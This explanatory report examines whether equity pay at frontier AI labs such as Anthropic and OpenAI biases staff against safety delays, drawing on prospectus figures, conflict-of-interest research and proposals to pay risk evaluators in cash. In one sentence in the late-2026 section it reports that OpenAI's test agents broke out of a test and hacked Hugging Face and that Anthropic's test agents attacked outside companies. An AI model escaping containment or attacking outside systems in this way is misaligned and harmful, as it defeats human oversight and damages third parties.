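# Paying AI lab staff in cash or diversified assets instead of company stock

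## How AI lab staff are paid and why their stock is disputed

Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable AI models, pay their staff partly in money and partly in equity, which means shares in the company or rights to receive or buy them. Technology start-ups have long paid this way because granting shares uses no cash and gives staff a reason to stay. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, the equity part has become unusually large. Critics object to it on safety grounds because the same employees help decide how fast to develop a technology that their own employers call dangerous, and slowing down could cost them a good deal of money.

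Two events in the autumn of 2026 sharpened the dispute. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, which required it to publish a Form S-1, a prospectus that describes a company's business, finances and pay to US investors. Much of what outsiders know about pay at Anthropic comes from that filing.

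### What a pay package contains

Salary is the fixed cash part of pay. Bonuses are also cash, and employers sometimes use them to retain staff. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI gave some research and engineering staff a one-off bonus, in some cases worth millions of dollars, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, citing The Wall Street Journal.

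Equity usually comes as stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a preset price, called the exercise price. If the exercise price is $2, using the option gains the employee $8 when the share is worth $10, but nothing if the share falls to $2. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once the employee has met certain conditions, usually working at the company for a set period. The employee pays nothing for the share, so an RSU has some value as long as the share does.

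When the share price falls, options lose proportionally more of their value than RSUs. If a share drops from $10 to $8, an RSU loses 20% of its value, an option with a $2 exercise price loses 25% of its gain, and an option with an $8 exercise price loses all of it. Early employees' options, which have very low exercise prices, therefore behave much like shares, while an option granted shortly before a fall can become worthless.

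Employees come to own either kind of award gradually, commonly over four years, through a process called vesting. Many employers add a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests, so that someone who leaves early gets no stock. The industry standard is twelve months. OpenAI shortened its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told staff that December that it was ending it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI scraps six-month equity vesting requirement for employees* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that she wanted new employees to take risks without worrying about dismissal before their first shares vested. Without a cliff, a new hire with a safety objection also has slightly less to lose, although several years of unvested stock still depend on keeping the job.

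Most of Anthropic's RSUs require four years of service. NDTV Profit reports that they also required the company's registration statement to take effect, which in practice meant a stock market listing. Until November 2026, these RSUs could not become shares without a listing, however long an employee had worked there.

### One grant from offer letter to sale

Krishna Rao joined Anthropic as chief financial officer in April 2024. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, citing the prospectus, reports that his hiring grant gave him 14 million options at an exercise price of $1.30. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years. Few employees receive nearly as many options, but the vesting schedule is ordinary. During 2025 he exercised 76,980 options for a gain of $385,285, or about $5 a share. At the end of that year he could exercise another 5,756,350,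 and 8,166,670 had yet to vest.

Employees who exercise options in a private company get shares they can't sell on a public market. They depend largely on tender offers, which let staff sell some of their shares for cash but seldom all of them. Anthropic's 2025 buyback, for example, let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, with a cap of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A much larger offer closed in April 2026, covering about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in all, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the total that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out by June at $14 billion.

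A public listing gives staff more opportunity to sell their shares. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, and it made the filing public on 26 October. On 18 November it priced 980 million shares at $83 each and raised about $81 billion, the largest listing on record, according to WFTV's *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*. Trading on the Nasdaq began the next day. By then, under the grant's schedule, about nine million of Rao's options had vested, each with a paper gain of $81.70 at the listing price.

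He could not sell all of them. A lock-up bars insiders from selling for a period after a listing, so that a flood of their shares doesn't depress the price. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. Eligible staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and may sell up to another 35% after the company reports its results for 2026. (IBTimes UK and VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* both give the annual results as the trigger for the second stage; another account gives the first quarterly results.) The seven co-founders wait longest. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* gives their date as the 365th day after the prospectus or just after the results for the third quarter of 2027, whichever comes first, though they may sell up to 29% of their stock in an earlier window.

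After the two opening windows, most staff may sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require a wait of at least 30 days between making the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many employees, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Companies usually reserve these plans for senior executives. Extending them to ordinary staff lowers the risk of insider trading and lets managers talk more freely about sensitive matters. It also means that an employee who learns of a safety test result that might halt a release cannot sell that week, and so still has the same financial stake when staff debate how to respond.

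Press accounts of Anthropic's total value count its shares differently. A fully diluted valuation multiplies the share price by the number of shares that would exist if all options, RSUs and similar rights became shares. Mint's figure of about $1.5 trillion at the listing price is fully diluted and implies some 18 billion shares. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reports that the stock closed its first day 17.1% higher, and the $1.76 trillion that Nolan (2026) gives for that close in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* fits the same count. Nolan adds that the company's market capitalisation had slipped closer to $1 trillion by 28 November. Market capitalisation normally excludes unexercised options and undelivered RSUs, but these cover only about 2.8 billion Anthropic shares, too few to explain the gap. Either the share price had fallen a long way or the lower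 figure also omits other shares, so the difference between the two figures is not a reliable measure of lost value.

### How much of the pay is stock

Anthropic's stock pay is better documented than its cash pay. NDTV Profit, citing the prospectus, reports that the company's stock compensation expense, the accounting charge for equity awarded to staff, was $1.2 billion in 2025 and $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million in the first half of 2025. These figures understate pay because they exclude the RSUs that depended on the listing. Had Anthropic listed on 30 June 2026, it would have booked $2.9 billion for those RSUs immediately. It would still have had $23.7 billion to book as the RSUs vest and $3.1 billion for other awards. These two future charges total $26.8 billion, or about $5 million for each of the roughly 5,300 people who worked there at the end of September.

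Accountants base most of that charge on an award's value when the company grants it, so it is a poor guide to what staff's holdings are worth after the share price has risen. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* reports that employees' 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion RSUs covered shares worth $232.5 billion at $83 each, or nearly $44 million per employee. That average is very misleading, mainly because it spreads the holdings of people who joined in 2021 over thousands who joined last year. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of today's staff arrived later. The average also ignores the exercise price, but that is only $2.91 an option.

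Outside estimates give a better idea of how the equity is distributed, though Reuters could not verify the models behind them. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former employees could hold vested equity worth at least $1 million before tax at a valuation of $1.35 trillion, according to a Reuters report carried by VCCircle. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that 598 employees other than the founders have holdings worth $100 million or more. If these estimates are roughly right, a few hundred people have fortunes that depend on the share price, while many recent hires have little vested stock and most of their potential gains depend on future years of service.

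Stock and options can make up most of an executive's pay. About three-quarters of chief executive Dario Amodei's $17.96 million package for 2025 came from new stock and option awards, worth $13.3 million, while his salary was $654,167, Financial Express reports. Rao's total for the same year was $720,250, nearly all of it salary, because he received no new awards in 2025 and his 14 million options from 2024 are not counted in the 2025 figure. Annual pay tables can therefore make someone with a very large stake look like a salaried employee. Equity also goes to staff who are not executives or researchers. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, managing calendars and expense claims, at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, and described equity as "a major component of the total compensation", according to VCCircle.

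The most recent company-wide figure for OpenAI comes from the Journal, which reported that stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people. That is about $6 billion a year, which the Journal put at 46% of 2025 revenue. This percentage is consistent with the $13 billion of revenue reported in *OpenAI’s financials have leaked, showing $21 billion in losses* (Edwards, 2026). Large technology companies that went public over the past 25 years typically spent about 6% of revenue on stock pay in the year before listing. OpenAI told investors in 2025 that it expected its stock compensation to rise by roughly $3 billion a year through 2030.

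The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary give the clearest split between salary and stock. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share-based compensation, for an average of 110 staff. Stock made up about 65% of staff costs, or £1.5 million per person, compared with £794,000 in salary, which is itself high by any ordinary standard. The subsidiary is small and does both research and commercial work, and its wage total may include one-off bonuses, so the ratio is at best a rough guide to the parent company.

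OpenAI's staff still can't sell their shares on a public market. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it until 2027, citing safety concerns. If safety was the reason, the company chose to make employees wait for their money in order to be cautious. Ingham notes that critics suspect the company's finances also played a part.

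Comparable figures for AI staff at Google DeepMind and Meta are lacking. Both groups work for companies that have been publicly traded for years, so they can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer. The price of those shares depends on advertising as well as on AI models. Reporters have, however, documented the competition for staff. In 2025 Meta tried to hire senior staff from rival labs with nine-figure offers, a few as high as $1 billion, and more than 20 OpenAI employees left for Meta, according to NDTV Profit. Google has lost researchers to Anthropic and OpenAI, and The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* cites the wealth expected from an upcoming stock market listing as one of the attractions.

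### The complaint, and three remedies

The price of an AI company's stock depends heavily on models that the company has yet to release. If Anthropic paused unilaterally while its rivals carried on, customers would probably move to newer models elsewhere and the stock would probably fall. Anthropic has told investors something similar. According to a close reading of its prospectus in the newsletter thezvi, the company claims that its business will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. So the people best placed to call for a pause would themselves lose money from it. Their exposure, the number of dollars they gain or lose when the company's value moves by a given percentage, can be far larger than their wages. A 10% fall in the stock from $83 would take about $116 million off the value of Rao's original grant, counting both vested and unvested options. His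 salary for 2026 is $1.25 million, according to a second Financial Express article titled *Anthropic IPO*. Most employees have far less at stake, but the complaint applies especially to risk evaluators, employees whose findings affect whether a company trains a model further or releases it. OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior post concerned with the risks of AI, at $555,000 a year plus equity.

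An employer can pay staff in salary and cash bonuses, whose value doesn't depend on its share price. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. An employer can also replace its own stock with a diversified portfolio, for example through index-linked pay, whose value follows a basket of many companies. Employees can also make a donation pledge, which commits a stated part of their stock to charity, and the employer may add matching shares.

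## How owning employer stock can affect decisions about speed

Changing how AI companies pay their staff can make the companies more cautious only if owning employer stock affects staff decisions. An employee might knowingly weigh a warning against the money it could cost her. Stock might also bias her without her noticing, by making her readier to believe good news about a model she wants to see released. Good intentions help much less against a bias she doesn't notice than against a temptation she recognises.

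### What an objection costs

An employee's private loss from a delay depends on how much stock she holds and how far the delay lowers the share price:

private loss = holding × percentage fall in the share price

Speaking up doesn't make that loss certain, since managers may ignore her or may already have decided to delay. Her expected loss is therefore smaller:

expected loss from speaking up = private loss × chance that speaking up causes the fall

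An engineer might earn $400,000 a year and own $10 million of her employer's stock. A delay that takes 2% off the share price would cost her $200,000, half a year's salary. If her objection has a 5% chance of causing that delay, raising it costs her an average of $10,000, about nine days' pay. Few people who thought a model might do serious harm would keep quiet to avoid that expected loss.

The expected loss grows quickly with influence. A risk evaluator with the same $10 million of stock, whose report has a 40% chance of delaying the release, expects to lose $80,000. An executive with $1 billion of stock and a 50% chance of delaying it expects to lose $10 million, a thousand times as much as the engineer, because the executive has a hundred times the stock and ten times the influence. Deliberate self-interest is therefore mainly a concern with leaders, and to a lesser degree with the few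 employees whose findings can stop a launch.

Nobody knows how much a real delay would lower the share price, though there are reasons to expect some fall. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic face pressure to keep offering better models to justify their valuations. Staff losses would also depend on how long the fall lasts. If the price recovers once the model comes out, only people who sell during the delay lose money. A delay announced just before Anthropic's second selling window opens would therefore cost many of its staff more than the same delay a few months later.

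Unvested stock adds a cost that doesn't depend on the share price. Suppose $6 million of the engineer's stock has yet to vest, and she thinks objecting carries a 1% chance of losing her job. That adds an expected loss of $60,000, six times what she expects to lose through the share price. She could probably replace her salary quickly at another company, but she would forfeit the unvested shares. If these guesses are roughly right, ordinary staff have more reason to stay silent because of vesting than because of the share price.

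Stock can also reward caution. Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 5% chance of an accident that would halve the share price, and that a delay would remove this risk but cost shareholders 2%. The delay would save them 2.5% on average, so even a selfish engineer who owns stock should want it. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the same argument for fraud: long-term shareholder wealth depends partly on stopping fraud early, so executives who own stock should be more willing to report it. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss discusses the limits that OpenAI's original structure placed on the returns of investors and employees. He argues that owners with less to gain from future growth may be less willing to accept a cost now for stricter safety standards.

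Employer stock gives staff a financial reason to prevent harm only if that harm reaches the company. A share price can't fall below zero, and shareholders don't bear most of the damage that an accident does to other people. The worst outcomes that AI companies warn about would fall overwhelmingly on the public, so the share price gives staff much too little reason to prevent them.

### Experiments on unnoticed bias

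The calculations above describe someone who knowingly trades safety against money, but most research on conflicts of interest concerns people who are trying to be fair. Safety tests of a new model often give ambiguous results, and someone who hopes the model is safe may accept weaker evidence that it is. People with little influence may be just as prone to this bias. An engineer whose objection would change nothing still stands to lose $200,000 if the model ships late, so the amount she has at stake may be a better guide to unnoticed bias than her expected loss from objecting.

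*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to act as plaintiff or defendant in a legal dispute and gave them extensive material to read. People's judgements of what was fair leaned towards their own side, which made negotiations more likely to fail. The bias arose because they gave more weight to information that helped them. The paper also reports the same bias in actual pay negotiations between Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards.

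These experiments are persuasive because they assigned people to sides at random, so participants could not choose a side they already believed in. AI staff, by contrast, choose their employer, and many joined because they thought its approach was right. When an Anthropic researcher judges a Claude model safe enough to release, it is hard to separate the influence of her stock from that of the beliefs that led her to join. The experiments also offer some hope, since training people to correct for the bias reduced failed negotiations.

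Auditing is a closer comparison, because auditors, like risk evaluators, must judge the work of an organisation that wants a favourable answer. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, asked 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms to assess five difficult accounting cases, though nine later withdrew their answers. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others. Imagining a client was enough to shift the auditors' judgement, since the cases were hypothetical and nobody's pay depended on the answers.

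The researchers then tested whether money makes the bias worse. They recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh to play the buyer or seller of a fictional company, or an adviser to one of them. After helping their clients, the advisers gave the researchers a private estimate of the company's value. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued it at $14 million, and an adviser earned an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of that figure. Despite this incentive to be accurate, sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

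Some advisers received a flat $9, some a payment that rose with their client's gains, and some a smaller fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them. The form of payment had no significant effect on the private estimates. Advisers on the flat fee were biased too, even though they gained nothing by favouring their clients. In a further experiment, every adviser received the flat fee, and the two sides still ended up more than $5 million apart.

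This weakens the case for fixing the problem through pay, because an engineer on a pure salary still works for one side. But the experiment was a weak test of what large sums do. An adviser on performance pay gained 50 cents for each $1 million change in the sale price, far less than someone with $10 million of stock has at stake. There were also only 56 advisers, or about nine for each combination of side and pay scheme, so the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may recognise the pull of money more easily than the pull of loyalty, but nobody in their experiments stood to gain or lose a large sum.

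The experiments gave much clearer evidence that people underestimate their own bias. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the further experiment, 57% of advisers bet they had come within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% had. An employee's sincere belief that her stock doesn't affect her is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't.

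Auditors who approve bad accounts rarely suffer the consequences personally, but engineers who believe that AI could kill everyone have their own lives at stake. This gives them a strong motive to judge accurately. However, the danger is distant and uncertain, so it may influence them less than a share price they see every day.

### Evidence from company pay

Studies of real companies involve more realistic sums, but cause and effect are harder to establish because a company that grants more stock may differ from its competitors in many other ways. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, addressed this problem for chief executives in the S&P 1500, an index of large, medium and small US companies, between 1992 and 2010.

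In theory, options could lead an executive to take more risk or less. The holder gains when the share price rises above the exercise price but loses nothing more once it falls below, which encourages gambling. But options also tie more of an executive's wealth to a single company, which may make a cautious person avoid risk. To find out which effect is stronger, Shue and Townsend used the fact that boards often set option grants in plans lasting about two years. Under some plans, the value of each grant stays fixed until a new plan begins, and then usually jumps. The researchers predicted the dates of these jumps from the length of earlier plans, so that an executive who renegotiated early couldn't distort the results. Other plans fix the number of options, so the value of a grant rises and falls with the share price, which partly depends on how the whole industry performs.

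Both methods gave similar answers. A 10% increase in new options led to a 2.8% to 4.2% increase in the volatility of the company's shares, a standard measure of risk. Most of the extra risk came from borrowing, however, and the effect on investment was modest and generally insignificant. Releasing a model is more like investing than borrowing. Most of the options in the study also had exercise prices equal to the share price on the day of the grant. Anthropic employees' existing options have exercise prices far below the share price, so they offer little protection against a fall. The study is good evidence that pay can influence leaders, but it doesn't show how large the influence would be at an AI company, or whether it would make safety decisions worse.

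For ordinary staff, the closest evidence comes from accounting fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances than they did in other years, and more than similar companies did. Among misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations. The researchers' explanation is that employees with options lose money when a fraud comes to light, and that managers use this to discourage them from reporting it.

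The trade magazine CFO reports that the sample covered 784 shareholder actions against 663 companies. The misreporting companies granted ordinary staff options averaging 2.49% of all shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Fortune (2017) reports a smaller difference, with companies granting 14% more options during periods of alleged misreporting. The two figures probably come from different comparisons, one between companies and the other between periods.

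In a published discussion of the paper, Sloan calls the evidence for this explanation "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects. Other explanations are possible. For example, a fast-growing company might grant a lot of options to attract staff and also be under more pressure to make its accounts look good. A company without whistleblowers may have hidden its fraud from more of its employees.

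Even if Call and colleagues are right, their result only partly applies to AI companies. Reporting accounting fraud reveals a hidden crime and will almost certainly lower the share price. An engineer who objects to a release is usually telling her manager about a risk that may or may not be real, and the price may not move. AI companies also have an obvious innocent reason to grant stock, since their rivals do. But an employee's potential loss is the same whatever her employer intended. If options make people slower to report a crime, they could also make people slower to report a doubt, because a doubt is much easier to dismiss.

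### The OpenAI board crisis

Staff who own stock can also constrain leaders who do not care about their own wealth, because an AI company can do little without its researchers. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised them jobs. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board.

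The staff had a lot of money at risk. OpenAI had been arranging for investors to buy some of their shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, reports that during the crisis outside investors were pulling out of such purchases and considering whether to value the company's equity at zero. At that value, someone with $10 million of stock would have lost all of it, compared with $200,000 from a delay that lowered the share price by 2%. In February 2024, with Altman back in charge, the investment firm Thrive Capital bought employees' shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

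The chapter argues that OpenAI made a design mistake by protecting its board from shareholders but then giving equity to employees and Microsoft. They could do the company far more damage than ordinary shareholders could, because it could not replace their skills or computing power. Weiss similarly concludes that directors of AI start-ups, despite having formal control, may give in to people who control the money, computers or knowledge the company needs if the company would otherwise fail.

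This account is plausible, but the chapter presents it as speculation, and there are several other explanations. Altman's dismissal surprised the staff, and the directors were far removed from their daily work. Many employees may have been loyal to him, or may have feared that the company would collapse and take years of their research with it. Microsoft's promise of jobs made the threat less risky, and competition for AI researchers was so strong that most of them could have found work elsewhere. Staff who owned no stock would have had most of the same reasons to protest.

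Simple self-interest also does a poor job of explaining why any one person joined in. Suppose that one more employee's support raised the chance of saving the engineer's $10 million by 0.1 percentage points. Joining was then worth $10,000 to her, the same amount she expected to lose by objecting to a release. If that is too little to keep her quiet about a dangerous model, it is also too little to make her threaten to resign. Shared financial interests may have mattered more by shaping what colleagues urged one another to do. An employee whose colleagues were all worrying about the share sale could easily have concluded that the board was being reckless.

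The crisis was also not about whether to pause a particular model. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said afterwards that the aim was to strengthen OpenAI and make it better able to achieve its mission. The staff's reaction is therefore only indirect evidence of how they would respond to a delay for safety reasons.

Even so, leaders who remember the crisis have reason to expect trouble if they pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post whose author claims to know almost nothing about how the companies are run, argues that a sudden pause could provoke a backlash of similar size. The researchers who build the most capable models would lose their usual work and could take their knowledge to a rival that hadn't paused. A company that expects this has a strong incentive never to pause. The post's remedies include early warning, a plan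 for moving people to other projects and paid leave. None of these involves stock, which suggests that losing interesting work may matter as much as losing money. A reader replied that companies should also pay people in something that keeps its value during a pause.

### What staff say about their own equity

Some employees say money would not sway them. In September 2026, the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over his fears about AI, his colleague Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Thomas works on safety at the company.

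Thomas's statement implies a very strong preference for safety. If the engineer would give up $10 million to improve humanity's prospects by one percentage point, then at the same rate she should accept an expected loss of $10,000 for an improvement of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. Anyone who means what Thomas said should speak up about almost any serious concern. But she must first estimate how much her objection would help. Nobody can measure a change that small in humanity's prospects, and a person who would prefer not to delay can sincerely conclude that objecting would make no difference. Thomas's willingness to give up his stock is therefore good evidence that he isn't greedy, but it doesn't show that his judgment is unbiased.

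Another Anthropic employee with equity gave a more detailed defence in an online discussion, writing that he doesn't notice his equity affecting him when he argues internally for things that would cost the company money. He added that if it did steer his behaviour, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes. He thought his social and professional surroundings distorted his judgement far more than stock did. He said that whether people live in Berkeley or San Francisco has at least ten times as much influence as equity on how they think about these questions. The other influences he listed were his secure, high-status job, his wish not to hurt people's feelings and the appeal of belonging to a group that knows important secrets.

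The Pittsburgh experiments give the employee some support, since the advisers' bias depended on whose side they were on, and how they earned their fee had no detectable effect. But his report that he doesn't notice any influence is weak evidence because, as a critic in the same discussion pointed out, people aren't aware of everything that affects their decisions. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals who remain largely unaware of it. The employee claimed only that equity accounted for a tiny part of his bias, and he accepted that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it.

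Even if he is right about the proportions, companies still have reason to consider equity, because an employer can change a pay package much more easily than it can change its employees' friends. The two influences may also be hard to separate, because an employee's colleagues own the same stock. If equity makes each of them slightly more optimistic, they will reinforce one another's optimism, and each will see it as the opinion of people she respects. Anyone who compared the effect of her own stock with the effect of the people around her would then underestimate the effect of stock.

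A colleague who was joining Anthropic to work on Claude's character took a middle position. He accepted that the conflict of interest was real, because equity could bias him and because what is best for a shareholder might not be best for the world. He planned to take the equity anyway, at least for now, because of what he could donate and the freedom and security it would give him and his family. His reasoning seems to describe the choice most employees face more accurately than either greed or complete indifference to money.

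Owning stock also doesn't stop people from arguing about whether to slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and has since given talks to staff at AI companies, told Mills that they continually discuss whether they should stop. He describes people who have a lot of doubt but keep working.

### Slowing down in late 2026

Stock does not seem to dictate what AI companies do. Amodei and Altman called for less speed in September 2026, just as their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with them, according to Hindustan Times. Amodei and Altman also promised to give outside safety evaluators early access to their systems, which could delay a release if the evaluators find a serious problem. Altman's postponement of OpenAI's listing had a more definite cost for staff who wanted to sell their shares.

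These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, that a company full of shareholders can't choose caution at all. But they came after a summer in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its own test agents had attacked outside companies. Another such incident might have cost shareholders more than a slower schedule, so a purely selfish owner could have supported some delay. The leaders also spoke at almost the same time, and each company would lose fewer customers in an industry-wide slowdown than in a unilateral pause. A company that calls for a slowdown also gives up very little until somebody acts on the call.

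The delayed listing is ambiguous too. OpenAI's finances may have contributed to the delay, which did not in itself slow any model's development. Anthropic went ahead with its own listing despite Amodei's call for a slower pace.

A small group of very wealthy people made these decisions in public, with politicians and journalists watching. An evaluator deciding whether a worrying test result is worth a second look works in very different conditions, and outsiders will never hear about most of the delays she might have proposed. The companies know how much stock each evaluator holds and how each one rated the same models, so they could check whether evaluators with more stock tend to report fewer concerns.

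## Paying in salary and cash bonuses

A company could also stop paying evaluators in stock without waiting for the results of such a check, as Scholl proposed in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024).

### Scholl's proposal and its variants

In a short post, Adam Scholl writes that he suspects making powerful AI safe is hard. He thinks that even if it turns out to be easy, survival may depend on getting some basic things right, and that AI companies are mostly failing at those. His example is that nearly everyone whose job includes raising the alarm owns stock that would probably fall if the company stopped building and releasing models, so they could lose a great deal by doing that job properly. Paying them in cash would remove this conflict. One reader liked the idea because it is so easy to carry out that outsiders could learn something from whether a company does it.

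The post doesn't define a risk evaluator. A reply named company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) as the obvious candidates. Leaders decide what happens after the tests and usually own far more stock than the people who run them, but they are easy to forget because "evaluator" sounds like someone who runs tests.

The new Anthropic employee who planned to accept his equity despite the conflict of interest later split the proposal into four questions in a reply to Scholl. The broadest is whether anyone at a frontier AI company should hold equity. If nobody did, a delay would no longer cost engineers, evaluators or executives money by lowering the share price, and colleagues would stop reinforcing one another's optimism about the price. A rule about pay could still miss the founders, because they own shares for having started the company.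 Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of stock in the listing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Anthropic's founders could give up nearly all their shares and still run the company, although founders often say they need their shares to keep control. Their votes come from a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mint reports that a founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing and still have a say in how that share votes.

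A narrower option, and the closest to what Scholl asked for, is to pay safety staff cash worth as much as their colleagues' salary and stock combined. In the earlier example, the risk evaluator would no longer expect to lose $80,000 through the share price by reporting a problem. But the executive who can overrule her would still have $1 billion of stock and expect to lose $10 million.

If companies refuse to do either, they could pay safety staff much less than other staff, mostly by giving them less stock. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also push researchers towards work on making models more capable. The employee thought that many strong researchers are somewhat interested in safety and also care about money, and that this group is growing. Finally, he asked whether, if companies change nothing, safety staff should face informal pressure to turn down equity voluntarily.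 Refusing it would mean a very large pay cut, because equity makes up so much of their pay. The people most likely to agree are those whom money was least likely to sway, and a leader who ignored the pressure would keep all their equity.

For a company that wants to act soon, paying risk evaluators cash equal in value to their stock looks like the best of these options, but only if "risk evaluator" includes the people who approve releases. Otherwise those people will still have a conflict of interest when they read other staff's warnings.

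### Converting a stock grant to cash

Suppose an AI lab offers an evaluator a $400,000 salary and $4 million of RSUs vesting over four years. Replacing the RSUs with cash requires several decisions, and a careless one can bring back the conflict of interest.

To replace stock with cash, a company first has to value the stock. A listed company can use the market price. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 48,200 RSUs are worth $4 million, so the company could instead offer $1 million a year over four years. A private company has to rely on a recent funding round or tender offer, so the result depends heavily on the date. Anthropic's tender offer in April 2026 valued a share at $25.91, less than a third of what investors paid in November. Anyone who had swapped stock for cash that spring would have missed the rise, and the risk of missing such a rise is a serious obstacle to recruiting.

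Once the company has set the evaluator's cash pay, it must not raise it to keep up with gains on her colleagues' existing stock awards, because her pay would then follow the share price again. It can safely match the dollar value of the new awards they receive each year.

The timing of the payments matters nearly as much. If the company pays the $4 million in yearly instalments and cancels the rest when she leaves, she has less reason to care about the share price but would still lose millions of dollars if she lost her job. The engineer in the earlier example had $6 million of unvested stock and expected to lose $60,000 from a 1% chance of dismissal. She would expect to lose the same amount if the $6 million were unvested cash. A monthly salary avoids most of this problem because she has already received what she has earned. A company that prefers instalments could promise to pay the remaining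 ones to any evaluator it dismisses, unless the dismissal is for misconduct.

The US generally taxes RSUs like cash bonuses, as ordinary income when the employee receives the shares. Any later rise in the share price counts as a capital gain. Some stock options get more favourable tax treatment, so an employee who gives up such options has reason to ask for somewhat more cash.

RSUs already cost the employer some cash. When shares vest, many listed companies hold back some of them and pay the tax authorities their value in cash toward the employee's tax bill. If a company holds back 40%, each $1 million of vesting stock costs it $400,000 in cash, so replacing that stock with $1 million in salary would cost only $600,000 more in cash.

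Paying cash also avoids dilution, the reduction in each existing owner's percentage of the company when it issues new shares. Paying the evaluator's $1 million a year in stock would require about 12,000 new shares a year, a trivial number beside the 18 billion in Anthropic's fully diluted count. Paying in cash, however, leaves the company with $1 million less each year. At a fair share price the two effects roughly cancel out, but existing shareholders take on the risk of price changes that the evaluator would have shared.

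### What cash leaves in place

The new Anthropic employee pointed out in his reply to Scholl that someone with no equity may still keep quiet to protect her salary or to avoid annoying people. An evaluator's raises and promotions also depend partly on how well the company does, and on managers who may want the model released. Paying in cash doesn't remove loyalty either, which was enough to bias the Pittsburgh advisers on a flat fee.

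In a column for The Information, Sam Lessin argued that technology companies should rely less on equity and more on cash bonuses, because the traditional mixture was failing both employers and employees. But bonuses need the most care, because depending on what they reward, they can give a risk evaluator as much financial reason to avoid a delay as stock would. If she has a $1 million bonus that rises and falls with revenue, and a delay reduces the year's revenue by 5%, the delay costs her $50,000. She would lose the same amount on $2.5 million of stock if the delay lowered the share price by 2%. A bonus for launching on schedule would give her an even stronger incentive to avoid a delay.

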